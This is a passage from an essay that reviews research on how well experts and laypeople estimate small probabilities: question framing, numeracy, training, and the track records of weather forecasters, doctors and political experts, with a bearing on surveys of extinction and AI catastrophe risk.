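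With δ = 1 and γ = 2, a forecast of 3% becomes 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.9409), or about 0.096%. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 0.0015%, so the experts' estimate goes from 8 times theirs to 66 times. The result is very sensitive to γ. If γ is 1.5, the 3% becomes 0.54%. The choice of γ matters much less for a forecast of 70%, which becomes 78% with γ = 1.5 and 84% with γ = 2.

There is good evidence that this kind of correction works for ordinary questions. Han and Budescu describe a geopolitical tournament with more than 2,000 forecasters, in which a γ above 1 improved the combined forecasts. According to a further analysis of that tournament, experts' forecasts needed less of this correction than other people's. Han and Budescu themselves studied forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment by 99 professionals whom the European Central Bank surveyed between 2001 and 2017. The median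 best-fitting γ was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment, so many of these professionals were too confident and needed the opposite correction.

Each γ was the value that scored best against known outcomes. For extinction, an analyst would have to use a γ fitted to questions about elections or inflation, and it isn't clear whether she should choose one above or below 1.

### Naming more ways for it to happen

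An event usually seems more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge how likely an event is by how much evidence its description brings to mind, and that a more detailed description brings more to mind. They asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. The average estimate was that 32% of deaths had unnatural causes, but separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

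Doctors make the same mistake about patients. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Some saw a list of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Others saw a list that named three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the first list. In another experiment, 52 physicians each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a patient, such as dying in hospital or living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%.

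People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Engineers often analyze a possible accident with a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Those who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without three of the main branches, including the ignition system. Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics also put far too little there when branches were missing.

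Part of the explanation may be that people start by giving every category on a list the same probability and then don't adjust enough. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen call the result partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). In five studies, they found it was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it still affected leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes helping other people state probabilities.

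Han and Budescu give a version of the recalibration formula for lists, which moves answers away from an equal share. Running the formula in reverse shows how much the bias toward an equal share could distort an answer. If someone believes an event has a 0.1% chance and the bias corresponds to a γ of 0.5, she will say 3.1% when the choices are "yes" and "no", and about 1.0% when the event is one of ten categories. A plain yes-or-no question about extinction is therefore not neutral, because it biases answers toward 50%, the equal share for two categories.

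More detail can also make a risk seem smaller. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2023) found that this happens when people learn the probability of each route to the risk. For example, a 58% chance of infection from a flea bite seems less likely when people are also told that one kind of flea accounts for 10 of those percentage points and another for 8. Participants in this study knew the total probability, whereas Tversky and Koehler's had to estimate it.

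Both errors could affect estimates of AI catastrophe. A survey that lists engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI will probably get a higher total than one that asks only about "AI". But an expert who works from her own list is likely to assign too little probability to routes she hasn't thought of, and nobody has a full list for an unprecedented event. The experiments with doctors, mechanics and decision analysts show that professional knowledge does not remove these biases, though none of the participants were judging probabilities below 1%.

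### Rare events in words and in experience

People sometimes give rare events too much weight in their decisions and sometimes too little. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues compared two ways of learning about a gamble, with 100 students in Israel. Half of the students read a description of each gamble. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, 64% of them took the certain loss. The other half learned about the same gambles by drawing from two decks of cards on a screen for as long as they liked, and only 28% of them took the certain loss.

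Much of the difference arose because the second group drew so few cards, typically about 15 in total, seven or eight from each deck. Someone who draws seven cards from a deck in which 10% are bad has a 48% chance of never seeing a bad one.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a similar pattern for very small probabilities. People usually treat them as zero, but when asked about them, treat them as much larger than they are. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect" because asking changes what the researcher is trying to measure.

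An expert on an unprecedented event spends most of her working life in the experience condition. She has seen many years pass without the event, so she can easily come to act as if it were impossible. When a survey describes the event and asks for its probability, she moves closer to the description condition, and we should expect her to give the event more weight. The comparison is inexact because Hertwig's students were told that the probability was 10% and only had to choose, while the expert has to produce the probability herself. The experiments give us a reason to suspect that survey answers are too high, but we can't use them to estimate by how much.

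### Whether any format is more accurate

To show that one way of asking is better than another, researchers need questions with known answers. People do well on some of these. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) note that when a large US survey asks older people how likely they are to live to a given age, the average answers are very close to the probabilities in life tables. But living to a given age is a common event, and most respondents have watched relatives and friends grow old.

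A reference figure can shift all of someone's estimates without correcting the pattern of errors. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They told one group the true figure for car accidents, about 50,000, and another group the figure for electrocution, about 1,000. The first group gave higher estimates for the other causes, but both groups overestimated rare causes such as botulism and underestimated common ones such as stroke.

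Giving people a known probability for comparison can also help. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting, and her first guess was below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure was around 1 in 50,000. This is one person and one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether the method works on average. The example raised her estimate, whereas the examples in the extinction survey made people's estimates much lower. Rodriguez could reason that allergies to stings probably kill more people than lightning does, but most people have no similar way to compare lightning with human extinction.

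There is better evidence on how fine the response scale should be. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that scales with more distinctions produce more accurate forecasts than coarse ones. The Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass killings around the world, quotes researchers who found that forecasters benefited most from precision when probabilities were very small, and could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance. A survey that accepts only whole percentages loses some of this precision, since anyone who believes the chance is 0.1% has to answer 0% or 1%. However, the finding about 5% and 2% doesn't show that people can tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

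Another option is to ask for a quantity instead of a probability. For example, a forecaster might name the inflation rate she thinks has a 10% chance of being exceeded. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, found this more reliable than asking forecasters to spread probabilities over preset ranges. It also avoids preset categories, which might pull forecasters toward giving each one the same probability. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so the nearest equivalent would be to ask for the year by which its chance reaches 1%. Their comparison was not about small probabilities, and reliable answers can still be inaccurate.

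The institute has been studying this problem. Morris set out plans to test whether good forecasters can judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they do better when they can compare a risk with something like a lightning strike. In 2024 Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a study led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov was finding that some question formats produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. The study had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. The comparison that produced 5% and 1 in 15 million shows only that the two formats give different answers, not which format is more accurate.

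Morris also proposed testing forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers can learn the true probability of an event. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the institute now does something similar with AI forecasters. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations, because researchers can replay a saved game many times and see how often each outcome occurs. The current work is about how one event in the game affects another. The same method would suit rare events. Researchers could replay a game 100,000 times, find an outcome that occurs in about 100 of the replays, and then ask people for its probability in several formats.

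## Whether numeracy and training in probability help

People who are good with numbers might be less affected by the wording of a question. Psychologists call this ability numeracy and measure it with short tests. The most widely used test, from 2001, has eleven questions. In one, people choose the biggest chance of getting a disease from 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

That test is too easy for most professionals. *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) cites a group of UK doctors in training who averaged 95% on it, with 64% answering every question correctly. Cokely and colleagues wrote the four-question Berlin Numeracy Test to distinguish between such high scorers. In one of its questions, 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. Test-takers have to work out the chance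 that a poisonous mushroom is red. The answer is 50%, because red poisonous mushrooms make up 4% of all the mushrooms (20% of 20%), and so do poisonous mushrooms of other colours (5% of 80%). At the University of Oklahoma, 51 students about to qualify as physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients under a doctor's supervision, averaged 44% on the Berlin test.

Years of medical practice don't seem to raise risk literacy scores. Friederichs, Birkenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Risk literacy assessment of general practitioners and medical students*, tested 84 German family doctors with an average of 26 years' experience and 92 third-year medical students. The doctors averaged 2.33 correct answers out of 4, and the students 2.34. The researchers also told the doctors how common breast cancer is and how often mammograms give right and wrong results, then asked how likely a woman with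 a positive mammogram is to have cancer. The correct answer was 9.2%, but 72% of the doctors answered above 80%.

The answer is so low because women without cancer far outnumber those with it, so most positive results are false. Suppose 10 women in 1,000 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, along with 89 of the 990 who don't have it. Then only 9 of the 98 positive results are correct. The doctors who got the problem right had scored higher on the Berlin test than those who got it wrong (3.00 versus 2.11). Only about a tenth of the doctors contacted took part, and Friederichs and colleagues suspect that those who did were more confident with numbers than the rest.

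These doctors had all the numbers they needed and only had to combine them. The same is true of people answering the mushroom question, and none of the four Berlin questions gives a probability below 5%.

### Using a probability and estimating one

Much of the research on numeracy examines how people use probabilities they are given. In the Asian Disease Problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. More participants choose the gamble when researchers describe the same options by the number who will die. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin (2008) found this pattern across five versions of the problem. Garcia-Retamero, Sobkow and colleagues (2019) review the medical research in *Numeracy and risk literacy* and conclude that such changes of wording sway less numerate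 patients more easily. Numerate people also understand risk information better. In the German sample that Cokely and colleagues used to develop their numeracy test, the quarter with the highest scores answered 84% of questions about everyday risks correctly, compared with 66% for the lowest quarter.

People also tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight. Psychologists often describe this with the log-odds formula from the previous section, setting δ to 1 and using γ to measure how far someone departs from proportional weighting. A stated 0.1% gets a weight of 3.1% at γ = 0.5 and 0.56% at γ = 0.75. A stated 1% is ten times as large as 0.1%, but at γ = 0.5 it gets only three times the weight.

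Experiments with gambles usually find that numerate people weight probabilities more proportionally. One exception is a replication with about 1,800 participants, in which two effects that psychologists attribute to disproportionate weighting appeared only among the most numerate. Even a large improvement would leave much of the distortion. Someone who moved from γ = 0.5 to γ = 0.75 would still treat a stated 0.1% as if it were more than five times as large.

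An expert forecasting an unprecedented event has a different problem, because nobody has told her the probability. There is less research on numeracy and unknown probabilities, and most of it is about common diseases. In *Too Worried to Judge*, participants with low numeracy rated breast cancer as more likely than numerate participants did, with average ratings of 3.13 and 2.18, a difference of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues cite studies in which less numerate patients overestimated their own risk of several diseases. But the frequency of breast cancer is public knowledge, so numerate people may do better partly because they have read the figure and remembered it, which they can't have done for human extinction.

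The most direct test of numeracy and calibration is a Swedish study, *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* (Winman, Juslin and colleagues, 2014), in which 213 adults judged 100 statements about geography, such as that France is larger than Costa Rica. For each one, they said whether it was true and how confident they were, from 50% to 100%. On average they were overconfident by 3 percentage points, but the most numerate were well calibrated. The correlation between numeracy and overconfidence was −0.33, so differences in numeracy account for about 11% of the variation. Numeracy still predicted overconfidence after the researchers controlled for a test of general reasoning.

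This is good evidence that numerate people use the upper half of the scale better. The researchers drew their questions at random from a database of countries, because a set with too many trick questions can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. Researchers can't sample unprecedented catastrophes this way. The 50% to 100% scale also leaves out small probabilities. An answer of 99% would imply a 1% chance that the statement is false, but participants could only answer in steps of ten percentage points.

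### Numeracy and forecasting accuracy

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analyzed 743 of them, who had forecast up to 199 political and economic events over two years. The correlation between numeracy and accuracy was only 0.09. Accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on a test of spotting patterns (0.23) and on tests of political knowledge (about 0.2). The best predictor was how often people updated their forecasts (0.49).

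The correlation of 0.09 is probably too low. The numeracy test had three questions, and between 86% and 93% of the volunteers answered each one correctly, so it hardly distinguished between them. Its reliability was 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The standard correction for unreliable measures would raise the correlation to about 0.29, although a correction this large is very uncertain. Everyone in the sample also had a university degree, which reduces the differences a test can detect.

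In *Developing expert political judgment*, a later analysis of the project, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) used the harder Berlin test and found that numeracy predicted accuracy in each of the four years. But all the predictors they studied, including training and practice, together explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in accuracy. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) likewise found that intelligence tests taken before another tournament consistently predicted accuracy.

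Newer research has found much stronger relationships. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave a battery of reasoning and numeracy tests to 170 people, and later to another 1,194. The correlation between combined test scores and forecasting accuracy was about 0.7 in both groups. The full battery took about 103 minutes, but a 17-minute selection of the tests had a correlation of 0.61 in the first group. One of the most informative tests measures denominator neglect, the mistake of preferring 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because 9 is more than 1. It takes two or three minutes, and its scores alone correlated with accuracy at above 0.5.

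These participants were more varied than those in the Good Judgment Project, which explains part of the difference. The tests were also better at identifying weak forecasters than at ranking strong ones, so we should expect them to be less useful in a group of scientists. The response format may have contributed too. Participants forecast quantities such as prices by naming values that they thought the quantity had a given chance of staying at or below. Zhu and colleagues found that some people gave impossible answers to questions of this kind, such as a lower value for the 75% point than for the 25% point. A numeracy test will identify people who are likely to make this mistake, but few experts on nuclear risk would make it.

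The same research project also produced a one-hour test that includes forecasting questions. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the test explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, and sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating on evidence predict accuracy even after accounting for general intelligence. Two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so choosing people by that cutoff would miss the other third. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) ranked five kinds of evidence about forecasting skill. A person's record of accuracy came first. Psychological tests, including numeracy tests, came fourth, just ahead of measures of expertise such as qualifications and publications.

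These studies measured accuracy mostly in the middle of the scale. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, writes that the tournament's organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. The most extreme points in the format that Zhu and colleagues tested were 5% and 95%. Some tournament forecasts will have fallen below 1% as deadlines approached, but errors there barely affect the Brier score. So we know that numerate people are better at telling 20% from 60%, but we have almost no evidence about whether this advantage extends to telling 0.1% from 1%.

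### What an hour of training did

The Good Judgment Project tested whether teaching people about probability makes them more accurate by randomly assigning volunteers to receive training or not. Correlations can't show this, since numerate people differ from others in many ways. The course took less than an hour and taught volunteers to look for comparison classes and base rates, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. Chang and colleagues report that trained forecasters had better Brier scores than the control group in all four years, by between 6% and 12%, and that the benefit lasted through each nine-month season. Training also improved calibration by reducing overconfidence.

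This is strong evidence that training helps on ordinary questions, because random assignment rules out that better forecasters chose to take the course. Whether the lessons in probability caused the improvement is less clear. In the first year, a second group, taught to imagine different futures and question their assumptions with much less statistics, improved by 11%, while the group taught probability improved by 10%. Trained forecasters also updated their forecasts more often in some years, which explains part of the gain.

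Chang and colleagues do not report the gain separately for very small probabilities, and readers can't infer it from the overall Brier scores. In the fourth year, training lowered the average score from 0.38 to 0.35. That improvement is almost 200 times the expected penalty for forecasting 0.1% when an event's true probability is 1%, so training could have made forecasts below 1% ten times better or worse without visibly changing the average.

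Training in probability might make experts' estimates of very small probabilities worse. If the events a forecaster puts at 10% happen 20% of the time, she is overconfident and would improve by moving her answers toward 50%. But several of the biases in the previous section make answers near zero too high, and moving those answers toward 50% would increase the error. Training might instead teach people to look up how rare such events are, which would lower their answers.

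In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which lessons they had used in explaining a forecast. Those who cited comparison classes were significantly more accurate, but those who cited "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", the lesson closest to unprecedented events, were not. Forecasters chose which lessons to cite, so those who cited comparison classes may have been more accurate partly because their questions were easier. The lesson on comparison classes has the best evidence behind it, but it is also the hardest to apply to an event with no agreed comparison class.

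Chang and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that comparison classes helped even with events that skeptics call unique, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses base rates whenever a situation looks new. But a forecaster who thought the Greek case had no precedent could find one by looking harder, because countries have left currency unions before, whereas there is no earlier human extinction to find.

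### From ordinary questions to very small probabilities

Kokotajlo argues that the habits of good forecasters seem to be general ways of finding the truth, and that people should also use them for long-range questions about AI, although the tournaments didn't test such questions. I think this is right about the habits, but we can't infer from it how accurate the resulting estimates will be, because that depends on which part of the task is difficult.

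Part of judging small probabilities is arithmetic. If an expert believes that a disaster has a 0.1% chance each year, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. Someone who isn't used to such calculations might say 0.1% for the whole period, which is too low by a factor of about 25. A numerate expert is also more likely to notice if she has given extinction a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because the second period includes the first.

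Winman and colleagues also asked their participants about pairs of statements joined by "and". A pair can't be more likely to be true than either of its parts, but on average participants broke this rule for half the pairs. More numerate participants made this error slightly less often (a correlation of −0.21), but it was common even among the most numerate. Forecasters could make a similar mistake by giving "extinction caused by AI" a higher probability than "extinction".

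Removing a contradiction also doesn't show which number was wrong. Suppose the expert first said 5% by 2030 and 3% by 2050. She could make her answers consistent by lowering the first figure to 1% or raising the second to 8%. To choose between them, she needs to know something about the risk itself. She needs the same knowledge to choose the yearly 0.1% before she can calculate with it.

No study appears to have compared numerate and less numerate people on a large set of forecasts below 1%, or tested whether training improves such forecasts. Researchers could do both using rare events with known frequencies and a logarithmic score, so that tenfold errors noticeably affect the results. If numerate people did well, that would show they can estimate the probability of rare events when evidence about frequency exists, but not that they can do so for events with no base rate.

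## Experts' track records with and without feedback

Some professionals make forecasts every day, and researchers can compare those forecasts with what happened. Weather forecasters have one of the longest records. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American forecasts that weather forecasters can state probabilities reliably.

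### Weather forecasters

For *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim collected almost 13 million forecasts of the chance of rain or snow at 734 places in the United States between 2008 and 2010, including about 1.4 million from the National Weather Service. In the colder half of the year, the Service's forecasts for the next day averaged 20.1%, and it rained or snowed 21.8% of the time. Its forecasts for later days were further off. In the warmer half, those for three days ahead averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because the Service's web page left out 0% and usually 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as 0%.

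Most of the probabilities that the Service used failed a strict calibration test. With 50,000 forecasts of 20%, for example, the Service would fail if it rained on fewer than about 19.5% or more than about 20.5% of those occasions. The test is too strict because it treats all forecasts as independent, even though a single storm can wet dozens of stations. Miscalibration also lowered the Service's score only slightly, by roughly a tenth of what the Service gained by telling wet days from dry ones.

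The Weather Channel did worse, although it could check its forecasts against the same weather. Its human forecasters adjusted the forecasts for the next six days, but longer-range forecasts came straight from a computer system. Forecasting the average frequency of rain every day would have scored better than its forecasts for eight and nine days ahead. In the warmer half of the year, those forecasts were even more extreme than the ones for the next day. Daily outcomes only improve forecasts if somebody uses them to make corrections.

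Tornadoes are a harder test because they are much rarer than rain. The Storm Prediction Center, a US government office, publishes maps showing the chance of a tornado, large hail or damaging wind within 25 miles of any point. In *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher compared the maps for 2,922 days from 2009 to 2016 with reports of what happened. The probabilities for hail and wind were about right, but those for tornadoes were too low. Where the Center gave a 5% chance of a tornado, one occurred more than 10% of the time.

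This result depends on how people read the maps. The researchers first gave every point between the 5% and 10% lines a value of 5%. When they instead estimated values between the lines, the tornado forecasts came closer to the observed frequencies, but the hail and wind forecasts were too high. On either reading, the forecasts generally beat the base rate by the most in the places and years with the most severe weather. For the strongest winds, of at least 75 miles per hour, they were no better than the base rate. Forecasters could hardly have done well on those, because the map has only one line for them, at 10%, and the true chance is usually far lower.

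Two forecasters at the Center, Vescio and Thompson, also tested themselves. *Subjective Tornado Probability Forecasts in Severe Weather Watches* reports the tornado probabilities they recorded in 1997 and 1998 for 166 watches, the alerts that the Center issues when conditions favor severe storms. They gave a 50% chance of at least one tornado 68 times, and tornadoes occurred in 47% of those cases. They predicted strength less well. Among watches with tornadoes, 8 of the 31 for which they had predicted a strong tornado had one, compared with 2 of the 32 for which they had predicted weak ones. They could tell where strong tornadoes were more likely, but predicted them about three times as often as they occurred. The Center has published tornado probabilities with its watches since 2006, and *Tornado Watch Probabilities in Practice* (Dunham, Krocak and Prestley, 2025) finds that they "perform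 very well".

Hurricane forecasters have a similar record. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center made 664 forecasts of whether an area of disturbed weather in the Atlantic would turn into a tropical cyclone. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez et al., 2026) found that the forecasts were well calibrated for the next 48 hours. For the next seven days, when forecasters gave a chance of 10% to 30%, cyclones formed more often than that.

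These forecasters had little opportunity to state very small probabilities. The hurricane forecasters choose from multiples of 10%, and the lowest line on the tornado map is 2%. Vescio and Thompson allowed themselves to go as low as 1%, and could indicate anything lower only by leaving the question out. So even the profession with the best evidence of calibration has published hardly any forecasts below 1%. These forecasters' errors at the lowest probabilities they used were mostly underestimates, by up to a factor of about two.

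### Doctors and political experts

Doctors also estimate probabilities at work, and some of their estimates have been far less accurate. In a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead, physicians examined about 1,500 patients who came to a clinic with a cough and estimated each patient's chance of having pneumonia before seeing an X-ray. Among patients whose chance they estimated at close to 90%, fewer than a quarter had pneumonia. Only a few percent of all the patients had it, so the physicians were partly neglecting the base rate, like the family doctors who misjudged the mammogram problem. They may also have given high numbers because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

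Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They made about 82,000 forecasts over roughly two decades. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subject than well-informed people from other fields.

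The 15% figure doesn't apply to events that are rare to begin with. Most of Tetlock's questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's debt would rise, fall or stay about the same, so a typical answer had about a one in three chance of being right. If the answers an expert called impossible were right 15% of the time instead of 33%, their odds were lower by a factor of about 2.8. If an equally skilled expert judged events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the ones she called impossible would happen about 1 time in 2,800. She would look well calibrated, almost entirely because the events were rare.

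Other experts on politics have been underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50%. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found this in more than 3,500 forecasts from intelligence reports. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts may be underconfident because they have to answer for their mistakes. Pundits have different incentives. Tetlock found that experts who gave more interviews and advised governments more often were more overconfident, though journalists may prefer to call people who sound certain. The experts whose estimates the public hears are therefore probably not a fair sample of the profession.

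### When experience improves judgment

Fergus Bolger and George Wright reviewed studies of expert judgment in 1994 and found good performance in six and poor performance in nine. They proposed that two conditions explain the difference. Experts need to be judging something they deal with at work, in a form they are used to, and they need to be able to learn the task. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) call the second condition "learnability" in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*. An expert can learn a task if she has relevant data to build a model from and finds out soon enough whether her judgments were right.

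Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They have observations and computer models, they state probabilities every day, and they know by the next day whether it rained. They also can't affect the outcome, which makes it easier to learn from. Wright and colleagues contrast this with a busy waiter who gives poor service to the customers he expects to tip badly. They leave small tips, perhaps because of the service, and he believes that he judged them correctly. A doctor has the same problem if she treats the patients she thinks are in danger, because she can't see what would have happened to them without treatment.

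Experience alone doesn't make people well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but one study found that they were no better calibrated than laypeople about how often certain hands occur. The researchers thought this was because the dealers had no reason to pay attention. Expert bridge players, who do have a reason to pay attention, have been well calibrated about the game.

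To test professionals on small probabilities, Wright and his colleagues asked students and life insurance underwriters, who assess applicants' risk of dying, to estimate how common and how deadly various hazards are. Both groups ranked the hazards fairly well but overestimated the probabilities, and the underwriters' direct estimates were no better than the students'. The underwriters did better when they compared two hazards and judged how many times more likely one was to kill. Trainee underwriters get little useful feedback because they learn by matching the judgments of senior colleagues, and an applicant they wrongly accepted may not die for 20 years.

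Wright and colleagues conclude that underwriting isn't really learnable, but they had chosen underwriters because the task seemed to match their expertise. If researchers decide which tasks are learnable after seeing who did well, learnability can explain any result. The weather records support that explanation more independently, because severe weather forecasts were generally most skillful where events were common. However, common events could also be easier to forecast for other reasons. The intelligence analysts' record shows that incentives matter too.

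Wright and colleagues expect experts' estimates to be suspect, and perhaps no better than laypeople's, for hazards that happen "rarely, if at all". One of their examples is British experts' attempt to predict how many people would die from eating beef infected with "mad cow disease". Nuclear safety experts may get no feedback at all on their estimates of major accidents. There is also little evidence that experts judge such risks better than the public. Wright and colleagues found nine studies comparing the two groups, and the usual claim that experts are more accurate rests on one of them. In that study, 15 experts' ratings of 30 hazards correlated 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for three groups of laypeople. But the researchers had asked for "risk", and the laypeople may have considered more than the number of deaths, such as whether people choose to take the risk.

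Knowledge can still help experts judge unprecedented events. An expert can learn about parts of the problem, as an engineer does when she tests pumps, and what she learns may rule out some answers. But she can't learn from experience whether her final probability should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. When a task can't be learned, Wright and colleagues recommend at least making the expert's probabilities coherent. However, in their own experiments they found no relationship between how coherent people were and how well calibrated they were, which gives little reason to expect this to improve calibration.

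### Cooke's classical model

If experts get no feedback on the question of interest, an analyst can test them on other questions first. Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-known method for doing this. The analyst writes seed questions, for example about last year's failures at a certain type of plant. She knows the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

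These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts how many true answers fell into each range. If s is the share of true answers in a range and p is the probability the expert gave it, the analyst measures the mismatch by adding up four terms, one for each range:

I = Σ s ln(s/p)

If the expert is calibrated, 2nI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, where n is the number of seed questions. Her calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance.

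Suppose Ann and Ben each answer ten seed questions. Nine of the true answers fall inside Ann's 90% intervals, five below her middle values and four above them. The tenth is above her 95% value. Her score is 0.68. Five of the true answers fall inside Ben's intervals, two below his middle values and three above them. Of the other five, two are below his intervals and three are above them. His score is 0.014.

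The analyst also scores how informative the experts are by comparing their distributions with one spread evenly over all plausible values. Narrower intervals get a higher score. She multiplies each expert's two scores to get a weight, and may give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. If Ann and Ben are equally informative and neither falls below the cutoff, Ann gets almost fifty times Ben's weight. She then uses the weights to average the experts' distributions for the question she really wants answered.

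Experts often give intervals that are too narrow. Shi-Woei Lin and Vicki Bier analyzed about 5,000 of the 90% intervals that Cooke and others had collected, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true answer. According to Recchia and colleagues, who describe the results, the experts were experienced professionals answering questions in their own fields, mostly for applied projects. In each of the 27 studies, the intervals contained fewer than 90% of the true answers on average. Overconfidence varied greatly between questions, and on some questions the intervals were too wide.

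Researchers can only test whether the weights help on questions they didn't use to calculate them. The real questions rarely get answers, so Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) used the seed questions from 33 studies. For each study, they calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. On a measure that combines calibration with informativeness, the weighted average scored higher than a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. This is good evidence that the method picks out more useful experts, but the simple average was better calibrated on the test questions. The weighted average scored higher overall because it was much more informative, which matters less to someone whose main worry is that the experts' numbers are wrong.

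The method works best if the seed questions resemble the real one. An expert on volcanoes who gives good intervals for the size of past eruptions will probably give better intervals for the next one. Those answers are weaker evidence that she can judge the chance of an eruption larger than any on record. Caution is warranted because Lin and Bier found that experts who were overconfident on one question could be underconfident on another in the same field.

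Seed questions about very small probabilities would be a closer match, but an analyst would need far too many. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, describe a version of Cooke's method for yes-or-no events, in which experts sort events into ten groups, from "0% to 10%" up to "90% to 100%". They cite a rule of thumb that each group should have enough events that at least 4 are expected to happen and at least 4 are expected not to. An analyst who used the midpoint of each group as its probability would need at least 288 questions. Adding a group for events with a 0.1% chance would require another 4,000. Experts are unlikely to answer even a hundred, and analysts usually consider eight to ten enough when the questions ask for quantities.

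Hanea and Nane propose a different score that they hope will need fewer questions. It compares the total number of events that happened with the number expected from the expert's probabilities. Such a test still provides little information about the 0.1% group, because ten events rated at 0.1% would add only 0.01 to the expected total.

### Experts, numerate laypeople and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test experts on an event unlike anything most of them had experienced. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 experts in the UK, mostly statisticians, mathematical modelers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the UK public. The public also took the Berlin Numeracy Test, and the researchers analyzed the top quarter of scorers separately. Everyone made four forecasts for the end of the year, each with an interval they thought had a 75% chance of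 containing the right answer. The table gives the percentage of people in each group whose interval contained the right answer.

| Forecast | Experts | Most numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

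Calibrated people's intervals would have contained three of the four answers on average. The experts' intervals contained 1.8, those of the most numerate laypeople 0.7, and those of all laypeople 0.5. The experts did much better than the public but were still badly overconfident.

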